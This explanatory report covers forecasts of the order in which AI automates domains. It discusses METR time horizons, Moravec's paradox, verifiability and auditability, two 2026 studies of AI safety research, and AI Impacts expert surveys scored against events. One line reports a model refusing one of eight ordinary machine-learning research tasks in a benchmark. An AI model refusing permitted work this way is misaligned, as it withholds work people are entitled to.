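Data from AI companies' own research work now allow a rough test of Kwa's prediction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons in these data with ones extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal reports that the real-work horizons at 80% success were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam found that the extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. This is only weak evidence against Kwa's prediction, because the period is short and Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from general capability scores instead of using METR's measurements.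 Any impossible tasks in the companies' data would also make real-work horizons look shorter.

OpenAI's agents could handle much longer tasks when the required success rate was lower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. With METR's usual slope, a 16-minute horizon at 80% success would imply a horizon of only about 80 minutes at 50% success. If the two figures cover similar work, success falls more slowly with length than it does on METR's tasks, and the agents fail at many short tasks for reasons other than length. Success also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

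METR's November update also tested models on work that is difficult to put on a time scale, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR had too few such tasks to estimate how fast models were improving at them, so forecasters can't yet calculate a lag.

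## Why some domains are automated before others

Horizons and benchmark scores show which domains are ahead but don't explain why. A forecaster who knew the causes could also rank kinds of work that nobody has tested yet. Researchers have proposed three main causes: how long evolution has shaped the human skill, how easily someone can check the work, and how much a model trained in one domain improves in another.

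### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that engineers could make computers play board games well but could not give them a small child's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors were under pressure to see, grasp and walk for hundreds of millions of years, so people now do these things extremely well and without effort. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, which is why it feels hard. A machine therefore has a high standard to meet in perception and movement and a low one in reasoning. If Moravec is right, AI should match people last at the skills that have been evolving longest, so it should master mathematics before house wiring.

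The age of a skill is hard to measure, so Schaal (2025) instead used how much trained people vary in ability. Following an essay by Ege Erdil, he assumed that trained people will all be about equally good at a skill that evolution has perfected. For *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, he added three other factors and had three language models score more than 19,000 O*NET tasks on each factor from 0 to 2, where 2 means most automatable.

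| Factor | Condition for a high score | Example scored 0 | Example scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Trained workers differ widely in results | Drawing blood | Devising trading strategies |
| Data abundance | Many digital examples exist | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge | The task needs little know-how that is hard to put into words | Inspecting event venues | Copying paper forms into a spreadsheet |
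| Algorithmic gap | The human brain has little advantage, for example in touch or social sense | Repairing plumbing | Writing software documentation |

A task's score is the average of the four factors. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counted twice. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed occupation groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked highest among individual occupations. Pharmacy technicians were also in the top five, but Schaal suspects an error, because the smallest of the three models rated almost every occupation with "technician" in its title as highly exposed.

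Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The two put about 76% of pairs of occupations in the same order, by the rough conversion used for earlier indices. When Schaal compared his index with nine older measures at once, it was negatively related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and to Webb's scores for robots, holding the other measures constant. This is consistent with the reversal between older and newer indices.

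Schaal takes the agreement with Eloundou and colleagues as support for his method, but it provides little evidence about Moravec's argument. In the same comparison, a one-point rise in the 2023 exposure score went with a rise of 1.06 in the algorithmic gap score and only 0.18 in performance variance. The algorithmic gap score measures nearly the same thing as the exposure score, since Schaal instructed the models to consider whether a person could do the task entirely through digital interfaces. Performance variance, the proxy for evolution, has the weakest link to exposure of the four measures.

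Tasks that score high on the other three factors also tend to need a lot of tacit knowledge, which lowers their total score. Devising trading strategies gets a 2 for variance but would probably get a 0 for tacit knowledge, while copying forms would get roughly the opposite scores. Averaging the factors with equal weights hides these differences, and Schaal has no data from which to choose better weights.

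Some past events fit Moravec's argument well. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when no robot could have put away the board and stones in an unfamiliar room. Tesla's self-driving horizon has also doubled far more slowly than horizons in software. Vision and conversation fit less well. Sight is one of the oldest human skills, yet by about 2015 software matched people at sorting photographs into categories on a standard test, nine years before models mastered competition mathematics. Nearly every child learns to talk without lessons, and this low variance should have made conversation one of the last skills to be automated.

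Data abundance explains both exceptions, vision and conversation. The internet holds huge numbers of labelled photographs and trillions of words of text, but very few recordings of what an electrician's fingers feel inside a wall. Data abundance may also explain much of the evidence for Moravec's argument, since people write down what they have to learn deliberately and seldom record what they do without thinking. Separating the effect of data from that of a skill's evolutionary age requires an old skill with abundant data or a recent one with hardly any. Vision and conversation are old skills with abundant data, and AI did well at both early.

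### Work that a computer can check during training

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a different cause in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, which starts from the observation that "some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve". A sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the post, gives examples of things that take longer to check than to produce. Checking every fact in an essay takes longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis thought of in a minute may take years to test.

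Wei's law has two parts: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually do every task that is solvable and easy to verify. As NOTA6 lists them, a task is easy to verify if it meets five conditions:

- answers are objectively right or wrong;
- a check takes seconds;
- many answers can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality;
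- the check can grade answers as better or worse, as well as pass or fail them.

AI automates some domains before others because of how reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, works. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. This can take millions of attempts, so it is practical only if each check takes very little time or money, and impossible if an expert must spend hours on each one.

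People can make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check it, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes these two cases. A program with its own tests can be checked wherever it is used, but a competition problem can be checked only by someone who has the answer key. A model can therefore train on thousands of such problems and then be given a new one that neither it nor its user can check.

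Wei's law predicts a rough order of automation, in which mathematics and programming come before essays and business strategy. The word "proportional" in the law can't be taken literally, because verifiability has no unit, but progress since the first reasoning models in 2024 has largely followed the predicted order. In 2026 AI proved famous conjectures in mathematics, where software can check every step. AI has done similarly well in physics when the answers can be checked. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a test of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at under $3 a problem. Because the test contained only problems with checkable answers, it doesn't show how much worse Astra would do on physics problems whose answers can't be checked.

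The law that tasks with automatic checks are automated first fits the years before 2024 less well. Language models learned to translate and write passable essays by imitating text, years before they could reliably do competition mathematics, even though neither skill has an automatic check as good as an answer key. Apparently, AI can learn a task without such a check when there is enough material to imitate.

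Housework is another difficult case, because anyone can see in a second whether a shirt is folded or a plate is clean, but robots still can't do most of it. Wei's conditions partly explain this, since a robot can't fold a million shirts at once and each failed attempt takes time and may break something. A forecaster who applies the law to physical work therefore has to consider how slow and risky the attempts are, as well as how hard the results are to check.

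### Work that a customer can check

Grant Slatton applied a similar idea to buyers. In *AI follows auditability*, an undated essay from the period of GPT-4o, he argues that AI will move through the economy from fields where customers can easily audit the work to fields where they can't. Art went first because a customer can tell at a glance whether a picture looks good. Programming assistants came next because programmers are good at checking short pieces of code. A friend of Slatton's had earlier expressed the idea as a sum. It makes sense to use AI when

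cost of AI + cost of checking < cost of doing the work without AI.

Suppose an illustration takes a person five hours to draw and a minute to judge, while a set of accounts takes ten hours to prepare and nine to audit. If AI does the work and a person checks it, this saves almost all the labour on the illustration but only a tenth of it on the accounts.

Slatton expected audiobook narration, background music, scripted call centres, non-literary translation and podcast editing to be automated early. He expected finance, law and what he called deep software work, such as databases and network protocols, to be automated last, because subtle mistakes in them are damaging and hard to spot. He thought professionals in these fields would use AI only as an assistant until it was "obviously superhuman".

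Usage data give this some support. Payroll clerks and legal secretaries had high exposure scores but used Claude little, while programmers used it more than their exposure implied. The evidence on deep software is ambiguous. OpenAI's agents failed at most complex coding tasks of the kind Slatton expected people to keep doing longest. But they failed because they couldn't do the tasks, whereas Slatton argued that buyers wouldn't trust the results.

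Checks during training affect which tasks AI can do, but checks by the customer also affect whether people let it do them. Domains can therefore be automated in a different order from the one in which AI becomes capable of the work.

| Work | Can a program check it in training? | Can the customer check it cheaply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small program | Yes, with tests | Yes, by running it | Early ability, early use |
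| A hard calculation with no known answer | Yes, on similar problems with known answers | No | Early ability, later use |
| An illustration | Only roughly | Yes, by looking | Ability depends on data, then quick use |
| Advice on a merger | No | No | Late ability, late use |

A customer's checking costs can also fall without any change in the work. In Utah, for example, physicians are due to go from reviewing all of Nolla's acne prescriptions to reviewing a tenth of them. If the AI performs well enough for that to happen, checking will cost a tenth as much, even though each prescription is as hard to check as before. Good track records may therefore lead to hard-to-audit fields being automated sooner than Slatton's sum would suggest if the cost of checking stayed fixed.

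### Two tests of AI safety research

When fields differ as much as law and illustration, there are many possible explanations for why one was automated first. Two studies from August 2026 allow a closer comparison, because both concern AI safety research but only one involves a task whose results are easy to check.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the task with the check. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, such as deception, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one behaviour at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, got its scores from a separate evaluator and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each safety test, the score was the share of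 the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method scored zero if it brought no improvement on one or more of them. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability were disqualified.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

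Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the top one would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations too high. But for all ten behaviours, the winning methods also beat the untrained models on a test the agents had never seen, so luck can't account for the whole improvement.

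The number of attempts also shows why a cheap check helps so much. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 150 attempts succeeds is about 95%. But someone who can't tell which attempt worked, and has to choose one at random, still has a 2% chance of choosing a successful one. An agent with a reliable way to score its attempts can therefore make up for poor judgement by making more of them.

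The other study tested judgement without such a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The right answer was the one experienced researchers preferred. Because researchers often disagree, those in the study scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers felt strongly about their preference and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

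The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and Baig and colleagues found scores as low as about 41% among the other models. Random guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's result may be due to chance.

Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, or about 51 pairs. Since it got 55 right in total, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that on such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. If so, some of the gap could close quickly.

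The two studies differ in other ways besides the effort that checking takes. The agents could run experiments, while the models in TASTE only read proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the models nor the humans had the resources to form a considered opinion. TASTE also measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them.

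*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) helps narrow down the explanation because it tests research judgement with quick feedback. The model under test decides which experiment to run and what to conclude, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight machine learning problems. On the other seven, the best human expert needed on average 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, this ratio has doubled about every three months for the best models.

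AI can exercise good research judgement when results come back within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed their tasks to be easy to verify. Their measure of the final result, which ignores computing time, has also not accelerated, doubling only every 14.6 months since 2023.

Other tests of research judgement from late 2026 support the same conclusion as TASTE. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals based on literature ending in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals close to the human papers in presentation, but furthest behind in their chance of success. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed small experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked their own proposals. They were worse at judging the experiments than at proposing them.

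When work is hard to check, it is also hard to record when AI became able to do it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. People might then hand over such work before AI can do it well, and the public record would date its automation too early. This mistake is much less likely with a program that fails its tests.

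### Transfer from one domain to the next

If training on mathematics also made a model better at law, it would matter much less how easily legal work can be verified, because a lab could train the model on problems with answer keys instead. If skills didn't transfer at all, labs would need separate data and checks for each domain. If skills transfer partially, the domains closest to mathematics and code would be automated next.

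Correlations between benchmarks can't settle how much skills transfer between domains, so researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first compared more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains in other domains. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, which needs checkable answers, also did well in other domains, but copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Transfer therefore seems to depend as much on the training method as on how similar the domains are.

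On a much smaller scale, Chen and colleagues found that when their agents trained a model against a single safety test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same behaviour. It did carry over when the agents trained the model against several varied tests. A lab that wants a general skill may therefore need checks from many sources, even within one domain.

Finished models give less direct evidence, because outsiders don't know what labs trained them on. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long computer tasks, yet both scored near chance on TASTE. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*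 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, although he says most feedback on the model was negative.

In each of these cases, ability transferred to the neighbouring task that has a fairly clear standard but not to the one that doesn't. Transfer so far looks too weak to offset the effect of verifiability.

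### Where the causes disagree

All of these causes imply that programming will be automated early and caring for a toddler late, so we can't use either case to tell which cause matters most. Tasks for which the causes imply different timing are more useful.

| Work | Moravec's argument and Schaal's factors | Checks in training | Checks by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a company | Early | Late | Late |
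| Preparing accounts | Fairly early | Early | Late |
| Wiring a house | Late | Late, because attempts are slow | Mixed |
| Choosing research questions | Early | Late | Late |

Predictions disagree most about management. It is the most exposed group in Schaal's index, and Erdil's essay also lists it among the work AI should automate early. But management decisions are hard to check, because the results of a pricing or hiring decision may take years to appear and nobody can rerun the company with a different decision. Managers' low use of Claude so far is consistent with the argument that work is automated later when it is hard to check, but it has other possible explanations.

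Software can generate any number of practice ledgers with known errors, so models should become good at bookkeeping soon. But a client who can't judge the accounts will still want an accountant to sign them. If Slatton is right, years should pass between the first strong test results and the first companies that file accounts no human has reviewed. If the gap turns out to be short, track records or insurance have probably replaced the audit.

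Only part of an electrician's work on a house is easy for the householder to check. The householder can see at once whether the lights come on, but can't see a loose connection behind the plaster that may start a fire in ten years. Even a capable robot electrician would therefore probably need an inspector for longer than a robot that paints walls, because the customer can see nearly all of a paint job. Moravec's argument is no reason to expect painters to be replaced before electricians, since both rely on the same skills of hand and eye that evolved long ago.

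Choosing research questions is the task that matters most for the speed of AI progress. People differ enormously in how well they do it and the literature is vast, so two of Schaal's factors suggest that AI will automate it early. The evidence from 2026 points to later automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI can't yet do so. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects people to hand over research tasks with a measurable score first and to keep deciding which scores are worth raising. Transfer could still change that order. If models that run thousands of quick experiments learn from them which questions tend to produce useful results, their choice of questions should start to improve on tests such as TASTE, even if no one has found an easy way to check it.

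## Expert surveys: the predicted order against events

Another way to predict the order of automation is to ask the researchers who build AI. The longest-running attempt is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. Respondents, who publish at leading AI conferences, estimate when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents. Later rounds had 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, the last reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 32 tasks from 2016 stayed on the list in 2022 and 2023, so we can compare three sets of forecasts with what happened.

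### How the answers become a date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 survey round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 18,500 researchers, offered $50 for taking part and got answers from 15%. The survey covered 39 tasks but asked each person about only four, so each task received around 250 estimates. The full questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, according to the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

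A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any lab wants to. This makes the forecasts hard to check, because if no lab has publicly succeeded at a task, it may only be that none has tried.

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to the task being feasible by year t, then

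pooled chance by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n.

The survey's forecast is the year in which the pooled chance reaches 50%. It can differ a lot from the average of respondents' own best guesses. For example, if half of the respondents are certain that a task will become feasible in 5 to 10 years, and the other half are certain that it will take 40 to 50, the pooled chance reaches 50% in year 10. The published forecast is then ten years, although half of the respondents are certain that the task will take at least 40.

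Respondents were also never asked to rank the tasks. The order comes from comparing the answers of different groups of about 250 people, so chance differences between the groups could easily swap two tasks with similar dates. Many dates were similar, because 33 of the 39 tasks in the 2023 round had forecasts within ten years.

### The 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) checked the first round against events up to February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to manage about 9 of the 32 tasks by then, and judged that it had managed 10. Some of the judgements were close, and his 90% confidence interval for the number AI had actually managed was 7 to 15.

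He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 in Levermore's first set of figures and 0.19 in another version of the same post. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as soon, they would have done worse. Their sense of the overall pace was therefore quite good.

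The experts were less impressive at predicting the order. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But a shuffled forecast is easy to beat, because shuffling assigns confident predictions to the wrong tasks. Giving all 32 tasks the same probability, 9/32, would have scored 0.22. Distinguishing between tasks improved the experts' score by only 0.01 to 0.03.

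Levermore's table also has enough data to calculate the concordance (the share of pairs in the right order). Pairing each of the ten tasks that AI had managed with each of the 22 that it hadn't gives 220 pairs. With ties counted as half, the experts' median dates put 61% of these pairs in the right order, and a random ranking would do as well about 15% of the time. Most of the success came from four tasks that the experts had placed at least 20 years away: deciphering a newly discovered language, writing a best-seller, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and proving theorems for top journals. Without those four, the concordance falls to 52%. One reason is that the experts hardly distinguished between the other tasks, with a median answer of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32.

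In writing and coding, AI advanced faster than the experts had forecast, while in games and robotics it advanced more slowly. The experts expected AI to take ten years to write readable Python code, and it did so within about five. They expected it to take five and a half years to do laundry and four to master the video game Angry Birds, but it had done neither after six and a half. Poker was an exception, since an AI beat top professionals in 2019, exactly when the experts had expected. Part of the delay in games may be due to a lack of interest, because labs that have moved on to language models have little reason to work on a game like Angry Birds. Levermore acknowledges that he could count only what labs had publicly achieved.

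### The 2022 forecasts and ChatGPT

The second round closed in early August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared its forecasts with events up to mid-2023, using three judges for the ChatGPT results.

The judges decided that ChatGPT had met five of the survey's milestones. The table shows when the 2022 respondents had expected each of them.

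| Task | Expected in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, with web access | 2026–27 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, with web access | 2027 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2027 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2031 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2032 |

These forecasts put the tasks four to ten years away, but AI could do them about three months later. The experts also gave future dates to tasks that AI had already done. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though it had won in 2019, and to write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had done so in 2021. Alexander counts nine tasks that AI had done by mid-2023, eight of them before the start of the experts' 90% intervals.

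Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the experts expected AI to master tasks and the real order. The task the experts expected soonest was Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't mastered. They were surveyed a few months before the release of ChatGPT, which could do five of the tasks. Alexander lists 23 other tasks from this round that AI had not yet done. Pairing each of the five with each of the 23 makes 115 pairs, and the experts put the ChatGPT task first in 52% of them, which is no better than guessing.

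Alexander suspects that many respondents don't work out a date but choose a number of years that sounds right, about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. If so, the forecast dates should get later as time passes, and to some extent they did. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast moved three years later, whereas always choosing the same number of years would have moved it six. This habit would also explain why so many tasks share a date. Half of the 32 median forecasts in 2022 were for 2027, five years away. Answers chosen this way would only sort tasks into three rough groups.

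Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so we can't use the two rounds to see how individual experts revised their views.

### Ten milestones from the 2023 round

By October 2023 respondents had been using ChatGPT for almost a year, and their forecasts reflected that experience. AI had already done 11 of the 32 older tasks (Levermore's ten plus the school essay, which Alexander counted from 2023). Grace and colleagues' chart, which lists the tasks from earliest forecast to latest, places those 11 ahead of the other 21 in 80% of pairs. This measures how well the experts knew the present, so a test of their foresight has to use tasks that were still undone.

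The 2023 round is useful for testing the predicted order because it added seven harder tasks. Grace and colleagues report its six longest forecasts as 12 years for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, 12 for replicating a machine learning paper, 17 for wiring a new house, 19 for researching and writing a machine learning paper, 22 for proving theorems fit for top journals, and 27 for solving a long-unsolved problem in mathematics.

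AI reached the last of these in three years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey question had given as examples. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

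On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most and counted 32 resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

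AI had also reached several easier milestones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human got 90. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and produced 11 patches. In 2026, Chen and colleagues' agents did the fine-tuning task by training small open models to behave better. Building a payment website has not been tested as directly, but METR's time horizon of about a working week makes it very likely that AI can do it.

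In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. But the survey's criterion is folding as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and there is no widely known demonstration at that speed. There is also no public record of a robot wiring a new house by itself.

The table lists ten milestones in the order the experts predicted. AI had not reached any of them when the experts answered. The loose reading counts a task as done if AI did most of the intellectual work. The strict reading applies the survey's exact wording.

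| Milestone | Predicted year | Loose reading | Strict reading | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Done | Done | Inferred from METR |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Done | Done | Chen and colleagues |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | By about 2030 | Not done | Not done | Physical Intelligence, for slower folding |
| Write a best-selling novel | About 2030 | Not done | Not done | No known case |
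| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2030 to 2033 | Done | Done | DeepSeek |
| Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | Done | Done | DARPA |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Not done | Not done | No known case |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 2042 | Done | Not done | Chen and colleagues |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Done | Not done | djbinder |
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Done | Done | Lean and Mathlib communities; Anthropic |

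AI Impacts gives the dates for the website, the fine-tuning and the novel. The years for laundry, the Putnam and the security flaw are ranges inferred from each task's place in the chart. The novel is a doubtful case because the book must be good enough to reach the *New York Times* best-seller list, and nobody can observe that until a publisher releases one.

### "Without more input from humans"

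All seven tasks added to the survey in 2023 require AI to work without further human input once given the task, and three of the outcomes depend on this wording.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet this milestone in the strict column, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A better candidate is AI's refutation in October 2026 of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve a certain logic problem. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The invariant subspace problem may qualify too, since a model found the argument and people only confirmed it afterwards. Checking a finished proof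 isn't input into finding it, so this milestone counts as done in the strict column.

The machine learning paper milestone requires an AI to start from a one-sentence description and produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Chen and colleagues' agents did the experimental work, but people chose the problems, built the scoring system and signed the paper, so under the strict reading the milestone is still unmet.

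The question about theorems doesn't contain the phrase, but it has a similar condition. AI must prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously", and must also come up with them. The famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked, so under the strict reading, AI did the 27-year task before the 22-year one.

The safest way to score the predicted order is to count only pairs of tasks in which AI has done one and not the other. The order of the completed tasks is unclear, because most of their first public successes came within about a year and a half of one another, and each shows only the latest date by which the task could have become feasible. The last column gives the score of the simple rule that AI does desk work before manual work.

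| Reading | Comparable pairs | Pairs the experts got right | Experts' concordance | "Desk work first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 21 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Strict | 25 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Strict, with the unsolved problem also counted as not done | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The third row is for readers who object that Anthropic describes only the core of its algorithm as free of human input.

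The same ranking is worse than guessing under one reading of the tasks and good under another. The experts expected laundry, a best-selling novel and house wiring to come before machine learning papers, new theorems and unsolved problems. Under the loose reading, AI has done all three research tasks and none of the others, so the experts got the order wrong in all nine pairings of a research task with one of the others. Under the strictest reading, AI has done none of the six, so those nine pairs aren't counted.

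The three scores also depend on the laundry task. If a robot that got little attention had reached the required speed by the end of 2026, they would rise to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.92.

These numbers are weak evidence. A random ranking of ten tasks would reach 0.83 or better about 6% of the time in the third row, and 0.64 or better about 27% of the time in the second. The ten tasks also don't represent the 39 fairly, since they include four of the six slowest and leave out most of the games. The comparison with the simple rule is more informative. Anyone could have used that rule in 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues' ratings had already put desk work far above manual work. The rule beats the experts under the first two readings and loses only if AI's achievements in mathematics don't count.

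The experts' largest error was about research. They treated proving theorems and writing papers as the highest human abilities, and so expected AI to master them later than wiring, a trade that thousands of people learn every year. Moravec's argument about evolution, which was 35 years old by then, and Wei's law both imply that mathematics would be automated before wiring. The survey predicted that robots would do laundry in about 2030 and wiring in 2040, and both could still happen on time. The survey would then have been roughly right about manual work and more than twenty years too late about mathematics.

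### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A question's wording affects the forecasts as well as the scoring. In the clearest example, one group of respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while another estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. The table shows the years, reported by Grace and colleagues, in which the pooled forecasts reached 50%.

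| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but in the 2023 survey the gap between them was more than twice the longest time forecast for any single task.

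Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to predict the automation of four particular jobs and name one they expected to be among the last to go, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

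Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. For the question about all tasks, people who named a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The wording can also change the predicted order of tasks, because it affects some forecasts differently from others. Levermore looked at ten tasks from 2016 and found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. For a Top 40 song, people asked to name a year gave a 50% chance in ten years, while people asked about fixed years gave a 27.5% chance within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors* gives both wordings equal weight, which is reasonable because nobody knows which is more accurate.

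Ranking tasks and occupations together leads to contradictions. The 2023 forecasts have machines outperforming people at every task in 2047, but they put the automation of surgeons' and AI researchers' jobs after 2050. In a single ranking, AI would be able to do every task in a surgeon's job years before it could do the job itself. The order is meaningful only among items covered by the same type of question.

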